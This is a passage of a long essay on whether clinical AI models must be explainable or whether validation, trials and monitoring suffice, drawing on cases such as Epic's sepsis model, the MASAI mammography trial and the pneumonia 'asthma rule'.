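Cinà and colleagues also doubt that the medical profession should be content with unexplained drugs. They think researchers should try to find out why treatments work, and that developers should build transparent tools where the drawbacks are acceptable. London could accept these views.

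### Is a laboratory test a better comparison?

In one respect, the radiologist's software is more like a laboratory test than a drug. Lithium acts on the patient's body, while the software gives the radiologist information and she decides what to do with it.

Boge and Mosig make a related point using Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". On the lowest rung, people know only that two things occur together. On the next, they have changed one and seen what happened to the other. The top rung covers what would have happened had circumstances been different. Most diagnostic models are on the lowest rung, because they link data to a disease without changing anything. Researchers can move to the next rung by giving clinicians the model's output for some patients, chosen at random, and comparing their outcomes with those of the rest. Boge and Mosig describe one such trial, with more than 15,000 patients,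 in which fewer people died within 90 days when an AI system raised alerts about their heart tracings than when conventional alerts were used.

Defenders of black-box models get less support from comparing them to laboratory tests than to drugs, because doctors usually know what a laboratory test measures. Troponin, for example, is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so a high level may mean a heart attack. A doctor who knows this also knows that an inflamed heart can raise the level, and can look for other signs before deciding on treatment.

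There are exceptions. In 1906, August von Wassermann and his colleagues introduced a blood test for syphilis that used extract from the liver of an infected fetus. They thought it detected antibodies to the microbe that causes the disease. Other researchers soon found that extracts from healthy organs worked too, so the theory behind the test was wrong. Doctors kept using it for decades because it identified many people with syphilis. But it also gave positive results for some people who had malaria or lupus instead.

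The Wassermann test is probably a closer match for a black-box model than any of the drugs. It was useful even though nobody understood it properly, and it gave wrong results that nobody could have predicted from the theory. Doctors had to discover these errors by testing people with other diseases.

### Are trials enough?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether trials alone can show that a treatment works. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim in the health sciences needs both statistical evidence, such as a higher recovery rate among treated patients, and evidence of a mechanism that connects the treatment with recovery. As Mattioli and Pelillo summarise the thesis, statistics alone may reflect a correlation with no mechanism behind it, and a mechanism alone may be a plausible explanation that nobody has checked.

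The long argument over smoking shows why someone might want both. Pearl's notation separates two quantities:

- *p*(cancer | smoking) is the probability of cancer among people who smoke.
- *p*(cancer | do(smoking)) is the probability of cancer if researchers made people smoke.

The statistician Ronald Fisher accepted that smokers had more lung cancer but denied that this proved smoking was the cause, because a third factor, such as a gene, might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Researchers could not ethically test this by making people smoke. Boge and Mosig explain how an intermediate step can help, since researchers can collect evidence that smoking leaves tar in the lungs and, separately, that tar causes cancer.

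Mechanisms matter less when a randomised trial is possible. If a trial assigns lithium at random, a gene cannot influence who gets it, so a large difference in outcomes is hard to explain unless lithium works. This is why evidence-based medicine usually ranks trials above reasoning from mechanisms.

Lithium is an awkward case for Russo and Williamson. If doctors must know the mechanism in detail, they should not yet believe that lithium works, which is hard to accept. If they only need good reason to think that some mechanism exists, they can believe it works, but a good trial may be enough to give them that reason.

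The thesis is also a weaker objection to black boxes than it first appears. Flagging a nodule as malignant is not a claim about a treatment's effect. The relevant causal claim is that fewer patients die when radiologists use the software, and most of that mechanism is easy to understand. A flag leads to a biopsy, the biopsy finds a cancer early, and a surgeon removes it. Only the step from scan to flag is opaque, whereas most of the mechanism by which lithium affects mood is opaque.

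Knowing the mechanism might still help researchers choose what to test. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, and suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models beforehand. This could save money, but judging by the failed drugs London cites, plausibility is not a very good guide to what will work.

### Scurvy and testable explanations

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that trials are necessary but often not enough. Their main example is scurvy. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed, in what many people consider the first controlled trial, that lemons were an effective remedy. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons in 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why. Suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy had replaced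 Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Manufacturers could then produce it cheaply.

This is a better argument for explanation than any of the four differences between drugs and software. The navy had an effective treatment and changed it without knowing which changes mattered. Developers who retrain a black box, or hospitals that buy a new scanner, could make the same mistake. Careful monitoring would have shown that the juice had stopped working, but not that copper was the cause.

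The navy still had good reason to use lemons before anyone could explain why they worked. Sailors in 1797 were better off with lemons than without them, and vitamin C wasn't discovered for more than a century. This suggests that people should use a remedy that works and keep trying to find out why it does.

For software, Boge and Mosig want explanations that experiments could prove wrong. They object to the usual practice of asking experts whether a saliency map looks convincing. Their definition, which they take from earlier work by Schuhmacher and colleagues, starts with a real tissue sample *s* and an image *x* of it. The network *f* turns the image into a label *y*, such as "cancerous", and a saliency map *h*:

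*f*(*x*) = (*h*, *y*)

The explanation is a hypothesis, separate from *h* and *y*, that connects *h* with the sample itself, such as "the bright areas of the map contain tumour". A laboratory can test this by staining the tissue for known cancer genes, or by cutting out the bright areas and looking for mutations. If it finds no tumour there, the hypothesis is false and there is reason to doubt the network too.

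They extend the idea to causes. A network might produce one map for tumour and another for tar, which would suggest the hypothesis that smoking caused the cancer. Chemists could check for tar, but finding both tar and a tumour would not prove that the tar caused the tumour, since a smoker can also get cancer for other reasons.

Boge and Mosig concede that in the pathology studies they review, researchers had not systematically run such experiments. Even if an experiment found tumour in the map's bright areas, it would show only that the map points to the right place. The network might still be responding to something that usually surrounds a tumour, which would produce much the same map.

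The approach is also hard to use while treating a patient. The obvious way for a radiologist to test "this nodule is malignant" is a biopsy, which she hopes to avoid. It makes more sense for developers to run the experiments on stored samples before they release the model. This would be a further kind of validation, so London would have little reason to object.

### What a defender still has to show

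The drug examples disprove the general rule that doctors should never use something unless somebody can explain how it works. Under that rule, doctors would have to stop giving lithium to patients it helps. But the examples don't show that any particular model is good enough to use. Doctors trust lithium because it was tested in trials, and a model needs trials of its own.

Because models are more sensitive than drugs to local conditions, defenders of a black-box model also need results for the version a hospital would use, from hospitals like that one. They should be able to tell clinicians what data the model receives and when it tends to fail, as a pharmacist could for lithium. Since nobody may be able to explain a new kind of failure, someone must watch for one and have the authority to switch the model off.

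## What does validation show, and what can it miss?

The company behind the radiologist's software would usually take five steps to collect the results that a defender would need.

| Step | What people do | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Run the model on cases from the same hospitals, kept out of training | The model merely memorised its training cases |
| External validation | Run the finished model on patients from other places or periods | It works only where its data came from |
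| Silent running | Run it on new patients as they arrive, with the output hidden from staff | It works only on stored, tidied data |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without it, and compare outcomes | Its output makes no difference to patients |
| Monitoring | Keep measuring after release | Its performance has since fallen |

The internal test takes the fewest resources. Developers have to divide the scans by patient, since a model that has seen one scan of a person's lungs may do well on another scan of the same lungs without having learned much about cancer. Even with a careful split, the test can miss errors, because the training and test scans come from the same machines and the same people labelled them. If those people made a systematic mistake, the model can learn it and be scored as correct for repeating it.

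### A sepsis model away from home

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, but early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient record software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

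*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

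Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had often spotted the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and timed its onset by clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. An internal test could not have exposed this, because the held-out cases were labelled the same way.

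The model is an awkward example for both sides of the argument about black boxes. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. Anyone with the formula could have followed it, but Epic owned the formula. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were among the inputs. A clinician who saw antibiotics on the list might well have asked whether the model's predictions added anything to what she already knew. Publishing the list would have been quicker than the study in Michigan, but it could not have revealed that the AUC was 0.63.

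*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the same model at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, roughly what Epic had claimed. A hospital therefore can't rely on one external validation from somewhere else, whether the result is good or bad.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds together many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The harder-to-read model did better at all four, but it also had better labels and local tuning, and nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

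The new version still raises many false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another site's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

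### Running in silence

During a silent run, staff treat patients as usual while the software processes their data in the background, so a bad model can do little harm.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system for reading mammograms on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK. The system caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the team included cancers found up to 39 months after the scan. The system's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with the reader's 95.2%.

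The team then ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in London, on 9,266 women. In roughly the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both studies, but a cut-off chosen on images from 2016 flagged too many women in 2023. Newer scanners may have contributed, since one newer machine in the stored images had a recall rate of 10.9%, against 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. The team raised the cut-off, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

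The team noticed this distribution shift mainly from the recall rate, and didn't need an explanation of any output to find it. A service can calculate that rate within days, long before it knows about every cancer. But the silent run was too small to show much about accuracy, because screening found only 73 cancers among those women.

### Dark rooms in Thailand

If staff can't see the software's output during a study, the study also can't show what trouble they would have using it. Google had this problem with its system for diabetic eye disease (diabetic retinopathy), which could not grade many badly lit photographs in Thailand. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme, the system found about 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's human graders found about 74%.

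Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied how nurses used the system in eleven Thai clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), they reported that the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which could mean time off work and a long journey.

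The system was arguably right to reject a photograph it couldn't read. The earlier test missed the problem even though it used Thai patients' photographs, presumably because human graders had already managed to read them.

Results in live use later improved. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk's group published a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who read the same photographs. Its specificity was about the same.

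### Radiologists and a die

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is normal there, or with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a study in which a deep-learning program called Transpara gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The radiologists could always see the score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, about 30% of the total, a radiologist first read the images without marks and then saw the program's marks on suspicious spots. The team told the radiologists to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. Before each session, a radiologist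 rolled a six-sided die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The marks showed where to look, as a saliency map might, but not why a spot was suspicious. A defender of black boxes can therefore cite MASAI as a case where AI succeeded without giving reasons, although it did give cues. The trial can't show how much the marks helped, because the AI group got the scores, the marks and the new division of labour together.

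The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screen and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gave the raw counts.

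| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team aimed to show that AI support would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. The interval also includes no change and an increase of up to 18%, so *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly describes the fall as non-significant, although ecancer presents it as a 12% reduction. The trial gives stronger evidence that radiologists did about 44% less reading without interval cancers rising beyond the team's 20% limit.

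The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screens. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so much of the remaining difference of 65 may be cancers still undetected in the other group. Some of the 65 extra cancers found in the AI group may also have been ones that would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that MASAI measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

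Its results also come from one country, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the team did not record ethnicity.

### How many products have a trial behind them

Trials like MASAI are rare. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. They found clinical performance studies reported for 505 devices, but only 41 of those studies were described as prospective and 12 as randomised. The summaries date from each device's authorisation, so they leave out any later trials.

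*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) found five randomised trials that compared clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI support, and pooled their results. The trials had 12,657 participants in total, but that count combines 58 physicians from one trial with thousands of patients from others. The review does not include the MASAI trial, which enrolled eight times as many people as the five trials combined.

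The pooled effect was 0.182, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.362. This is a standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the spread of results within them, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The estimated range for the effect in a new setting was −0.24 to 0.60, so AI support could make diagnosis worse. Without the trial with the largest effect, the result was no longer statistically significant.

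The review's overall pooled effect of 0.182 is also inconsistent with its other figures. It gives a pooled effect of 0.381 for the four deep-learning trials and an effect of 0.022 for the fifth, the small trial with 58 physicians. Weighting these two figures by their precision gives about 0.32. The review describes its evidence as preliminary, and it is hard to give the overall figure much weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

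### Watching a model that changes what it measures

To monitor a model, a hospital has to keep comparing the model's output with what happens to patients. This is harder than it sounds because the output can affect what happens, or at least what staff record.

In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the study could then count a false alarm as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. Their definition also left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom a warning would have mattered most.

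The opposite error is also possible. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital could avoid both errors by withholding alerts for some patients at random, but staff may be reluctant to do this with a tool they depend on.

Monitoring is slow when few patients have the disease. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and four of them have cancer. If the software's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, it would catch an average of 2.4 cancers a week instead of 3.2, and it would take months to distinguish that drop from chance. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week in London and said these made drift harder to detect.

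Clinicians can change as well. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall. But a hospital that monitored only the software would not have noticed it.

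### Twenty patients in a thousand

Suppose testers run the radiologist's software on scans of 1,000 confirmed cancers, 20 of them in patients with scarred lungs.

| Invented figures | Cancers | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 980 | 892 | 91% | 89% to 93% |
| Scarred lungs | 20 | 8 | 40% | about 19% to 64% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

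A report that gave only the bottom row would be accurate but badly misleading for a patient with scarred lungs. The middle row shows that the software does much worse for these patients, but not how much worse, because its true sensitivity for them could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

Testers could miss a milder failure even if they looked for it. If the software had found 15 of the 20 cancers, its sensitivity in this group would be 75%, with a confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. That range includes 90%, so the testers could not rule out that the software works just as well in scarred lungs.

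Testers need about 92 cancers from a patient group to measure a sensitivity of 40% in that group to within 10 percentage points. If the group accounts for 2% of all cancers, they must collect about 4,600 cancers in total. A breast screening trial that found 8 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly MASAI's rate, would have to enrol more than half a million women to find that many.

Kelly and colleagues had this difficulty with real patients. Of the 115,973 women in their study, 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity, and in this group the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's. The interval for this difference ran from 16 points lower to no difference. The group had too few cancers for a firm conclusion.

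Collecting 92 cancers from patients with scarred lungs is much easier than enlarging the whole study, but researchers must first suspect that scarring matters.

### A model with no single task

All five steps depend on the model having a defined task. Epic's model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and testers can look up which patients had it. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, can answer a question about a rash, summarise a letter or suggest a dose. Its answer may also change with the wording of the request, so testers can't report a single sensitivity for it.

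Lack and colleagues warn of a "fallacy of composition", in which people see a system do well at one narrow task and infer that it is competent at untested ones. They think the risk is greater when software writes fluently, because people who write fluently usually have more general abilities too.

A hospital could meet the standard by limiting a general model to one use. It might approve one version of the model to draft discharge summaries from its own records, with fixed instructions, and take that use through the five steps. Clinicians would count errors such as a missing allergy or an invented drug, without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written each summary. This is roughly what London's condition of named uses requires. The results would not show how well the model handles rashes, so the hospital would also have to block other requests or persuade staff not to make them.

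Researchers could instead test access to the model by giving it to randomly chosen doctors to use however they like, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would cover the real mixture of uses, but good results from using the model for summaries might hide harm from using it for doses, much as the results for the 980 patients hid those for the 20.

Testing the model by itself is not enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases rather than patients, and newer models might give a different result, but finding out would take another trial. Language models go out of date faster than a trial like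 MASAI can finish, so a hospital that kept up with new versions would depend heavily on monitoring.

### Do hospitals have to choose?

Cinà and colleagues argue that validation versus explanation is a false dichotomy. They think every tool should be thoroughly evaluated, and that whether it also needs explanations depends on what it is for. A tool that predicts complications may need them if clinicians are supposed to judge the reasons for the predicted risk, while software that reconstructs images in the background may not.

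They add that validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over these tools. MASAI supports their complaint that trials are slow. Its first participant joined in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. A hospital buying the program by then might well receive a later version than the one tested.

Cinà and colleagues' proposal to discard implausible models before a trial could therefore save years. They also suggest that explanations could show which patient characteristics a trial should balance between its groups. Whether discarding models early works depends on how well people can judge plausibility. Suppose five of 20 candidate models would help patients. If inspection removes ten of the 15 useless models and one of the five useful ones, researchers run nine trials instead of 20 and still find four useful models. If inspection is no better than a coin toss, they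 run about ten trials and find two or three. Cinà and colleagues don't estimate how often inspection would be right. It is presumably better than a coin toss for at least some faults, because developers have used it to catch some models relying on shortcuts.

The usual reply is that people find distribution shift by testing a model and measuring its performance. Blackman and Veerapen make one version of this argument, and Lack and colleagues make another. The London screening sites are good evidence for it. Saliency maps would probably have looked normal there, because the system was still ranking the mammograms well and only the cut-off was wrong.

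The reply is less convincing when the harm is hard to count. In the closed-factory example that Véliz and colleagues imagine, the hospital's figures may look fine for years. But if an accurate explanation listed a patient's postcode as a reason for the rating, a local doctor who knew the factory had closed could object to the first case she saw. She would still need figures to find out how many other patients the mistake had affected.

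## What can looking inside a model catch, and does it cost accuracy?

The closed factory is hypothetical, but there is a real case from the 1990s. Researchers discovered that a model trained on hospital records could learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia, when it actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. Advocates of readable models often cite this case, but London thinks it supports his position.

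### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of patients, the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of death.

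The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. If doctors had used the prediction to send asthma patients home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers reasoned that the neural network must have learned this rule because the simpler program had, but nobody saw it inside the network. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong with it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had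 made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

### How an additive model exposes the rule

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a newer method. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and included 46 features for each patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

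The method was a generalised additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature. To score a patient, it reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

log odds of death = *β*₀ + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

Here *β*₀ is the same baseline for everyone, and the log odds is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The team also used GA2M, an extension that adds terms for pairs of features. The extended model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and people can view each one as a heat map.

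In the pneumonia data the baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 and the risk is about 19%. A doctor can follow this calculation and disagree with any part of it.

The team saw that the term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. They also found problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data contained no rates in that range, apparently because staff had recorded normal rates as zero.

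Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it treats asthma as making no difference, which is also false. To redraw it, an expert has to estimate how much asthma raises the risk, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Testing the repaired model on the held-out patients wouldn't show whether the repair was right. Those patients were treated in the same way as the patients the model was trained on, so the unrepaired model would probably score better.

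### What the readable model cost

London wrote that the asthma finding led Caruana and colleagues to prefer less accurate but more transparent models. That is a fair description of the decision in the 1990s, but it doesn't fit the models they built for the 2015 paper. They reported these AUCs for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

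| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia and practically tied for the highest for readmission. The comparison leaves out the neural network that caused the worry, but Caruana and colleagues say its AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these pneumonia patients. That would put it at about 0.86, about the same as GA2M.

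The differences are small. If deaths were evenly spread, about 470 of the test patients died, which leaves each pneumonia AUC uncertain by roughly 0.02 in either direction. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise, but the figures are still better evidence that readability did not reduce accuracy here than that it improved it.

Calling the readmission model "readable" also means less, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Each is easy to understand, but hardly anyone will check them all. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they change a patient's risk, since often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient. This helps with a single patient, but a dangerous term could still go unnoticed among the thousands ranked lower.

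### Was the prediction wrong?

London argues that the pneumonia model predicted correctly, because asthmatic patients who received the usual care were less likely to die. The prediction is wrong only if someone takes it as a patient's risk before any treatment, a use nobody had validated. He adds that every patient's outcome depends partly on care that the records leave out, so the problem isn't confined to asthma. A hospital could use the model to find patients who do badly under the usual care and may need more of it.

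He is right about the source of the error. Looking inside a model, whether GA2M or the neural network, can't turn these records into evidence about untreated patients. A hospital that followed his rule about named uses would not have let either model decide admissions until somebody had tested it for that purpose.

But such a test would be a trial in which doctors sent some patients home on the model's advice. The researchers in the 1990s were planning a trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate model. By reading the rule, they learned about the asthma problem before they had put anyone at risk. In a trial, they might have learned about it from the deaths of asthmatic patients, or missed it if there were too few of these patients to affect the overall result.

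London also says that with fuller information about treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That could work only if the records included enough asthmatic patients who hadn't received intensive care. If hospitals nearly always sent asthmatic patients there, more detail about treatment would not supply the missing cases.

The researchers found the rule in one model and drew a conclusion about another, which suggests a compromise that neither side discusses. Developers who want to use a black box could also train a readable model on the same records to see which patterns a model might learn from them. This wouldn't reduce the black box's accuracy, but it would miss any pattern too complicated for the readable model to represent.

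In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case is good evidence for inspecting a model before a trial, but weaker evidence for Caruana's stricter rule, since the experts recognised the fault only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous.

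### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The asthma rule at least reflected something about the patients' care. A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from a collection of 158,323, drawn from three American institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. The team also trained a network that almost always identified which hospital system an X-ray came from. Knowing this would help predict pneumonia, because about a third of the X-rays from one institution showed it, compared with about 1% at another.

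Such a clue can raise a model's AUC well above chance. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 340 from the first and 10 from the second. A model scores the X-rays only by hospital, giving all those from the first the same high score and all those from the second the same low one. If testers pick a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, the model ranks them correctly 58% of the time and gives them equal scores 41% of the time. Since a tie counts as half, its AUC is about 0.79. Within either hospital, its AUC is only 0.5 because every X-ray gets the same score.

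An internal test on the pooled X-rays would give the same 0.79. Testers could find this model's flaw without an explanation of any output, either by scoring it separately on each hospital's X-rays or by testing it at a third hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to see which parts of chest X-rays influenced networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately. According to Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, many of the networks relied on features such as text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The networks were less accurate on X-rays from new hospitals.

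Inspection therefore explained the failure that testing at new hospitals had revealed. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external testing may not be enough, because a shortcut can work at more than one hospital. For instance, many hospitals might use a portable machine for patients too ill to stand. If that machine prints its own label on the image, a network that reads the label could do well at all of them, yet be useless for telling apart two patients X-rayed on the same machine.

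### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Someone who suspects that the model relies on the text markers can cover them and see whether the output changes, but a shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder to find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in training images, so that they could verify that the models relied on them. They then assessed how well three kinds of explanation would reveal the shortcut to a user who didn't know what it was:

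- feature attribution
- concept activation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names
- training point ranking, which lists the training cases that did most to shape an output

None of them was effective when the user didn't know about the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attribution also raised false alarms by pointing to shortcuts that a model wasn't using.

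This result is compatible with what DeGrave and colleagues found. A text marker is in one corner of the image, so a saliency map can highlight it and a person can recognise it. A blur has no particular location, and someone who sees the background highlighted may not guess why. Concept activation has a more basic limitation, since a user has to name a concept before testing for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the failure is. It also compares explanations of models that use a planted shortcut with explanations of models that don't, and concludes that some post hoc methods may be effective. But a method can produce different explanations for the two kinds of model without making the fault obvious to a person, and a hospital usually has no shortcut-free copy of its model to compare. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably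 detect such faults, and defend them for other benefits.

Some researchers now look for shortcuts in the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If the sharpness detector can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, sharpness is a shortcut that any model trained on those X-rays could learn. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

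*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that checks X-rays before anyone trains a model on them and suggests which ones a person should review. It is meant to catch problems like text annotations and unusual patient positions. This could keep a model from learning many shortcuts, but only the kinds somebody has already thought to check for. The tool can't show which of the remaining patterns a finished model uses.

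### Inspecting a model and explaining one output

An auditor inspecting a model needs different information from a radiologist asking about one nodule. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) separate explanations of single cases from information about how a system works overall, and they want developers to prepare both before clinical testing begins. In their example, developers rank the inputs of a sepsis model by their influence across all patients. If features with no known connection to sepsis rank near the top, the developers have a reason to investigate.

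The auditor can also handle unreliable explanations better than a radiologist can. If a saliency map highlights a text marker, she can erase the marker from 1,000 X-rays and count how many outputs change. A false alarm takes her an afternoon to rule out. A radiologist who sees the same misleading map may dismiss a correct warning about a cancer, and she has neither the time nor the data to check the map.

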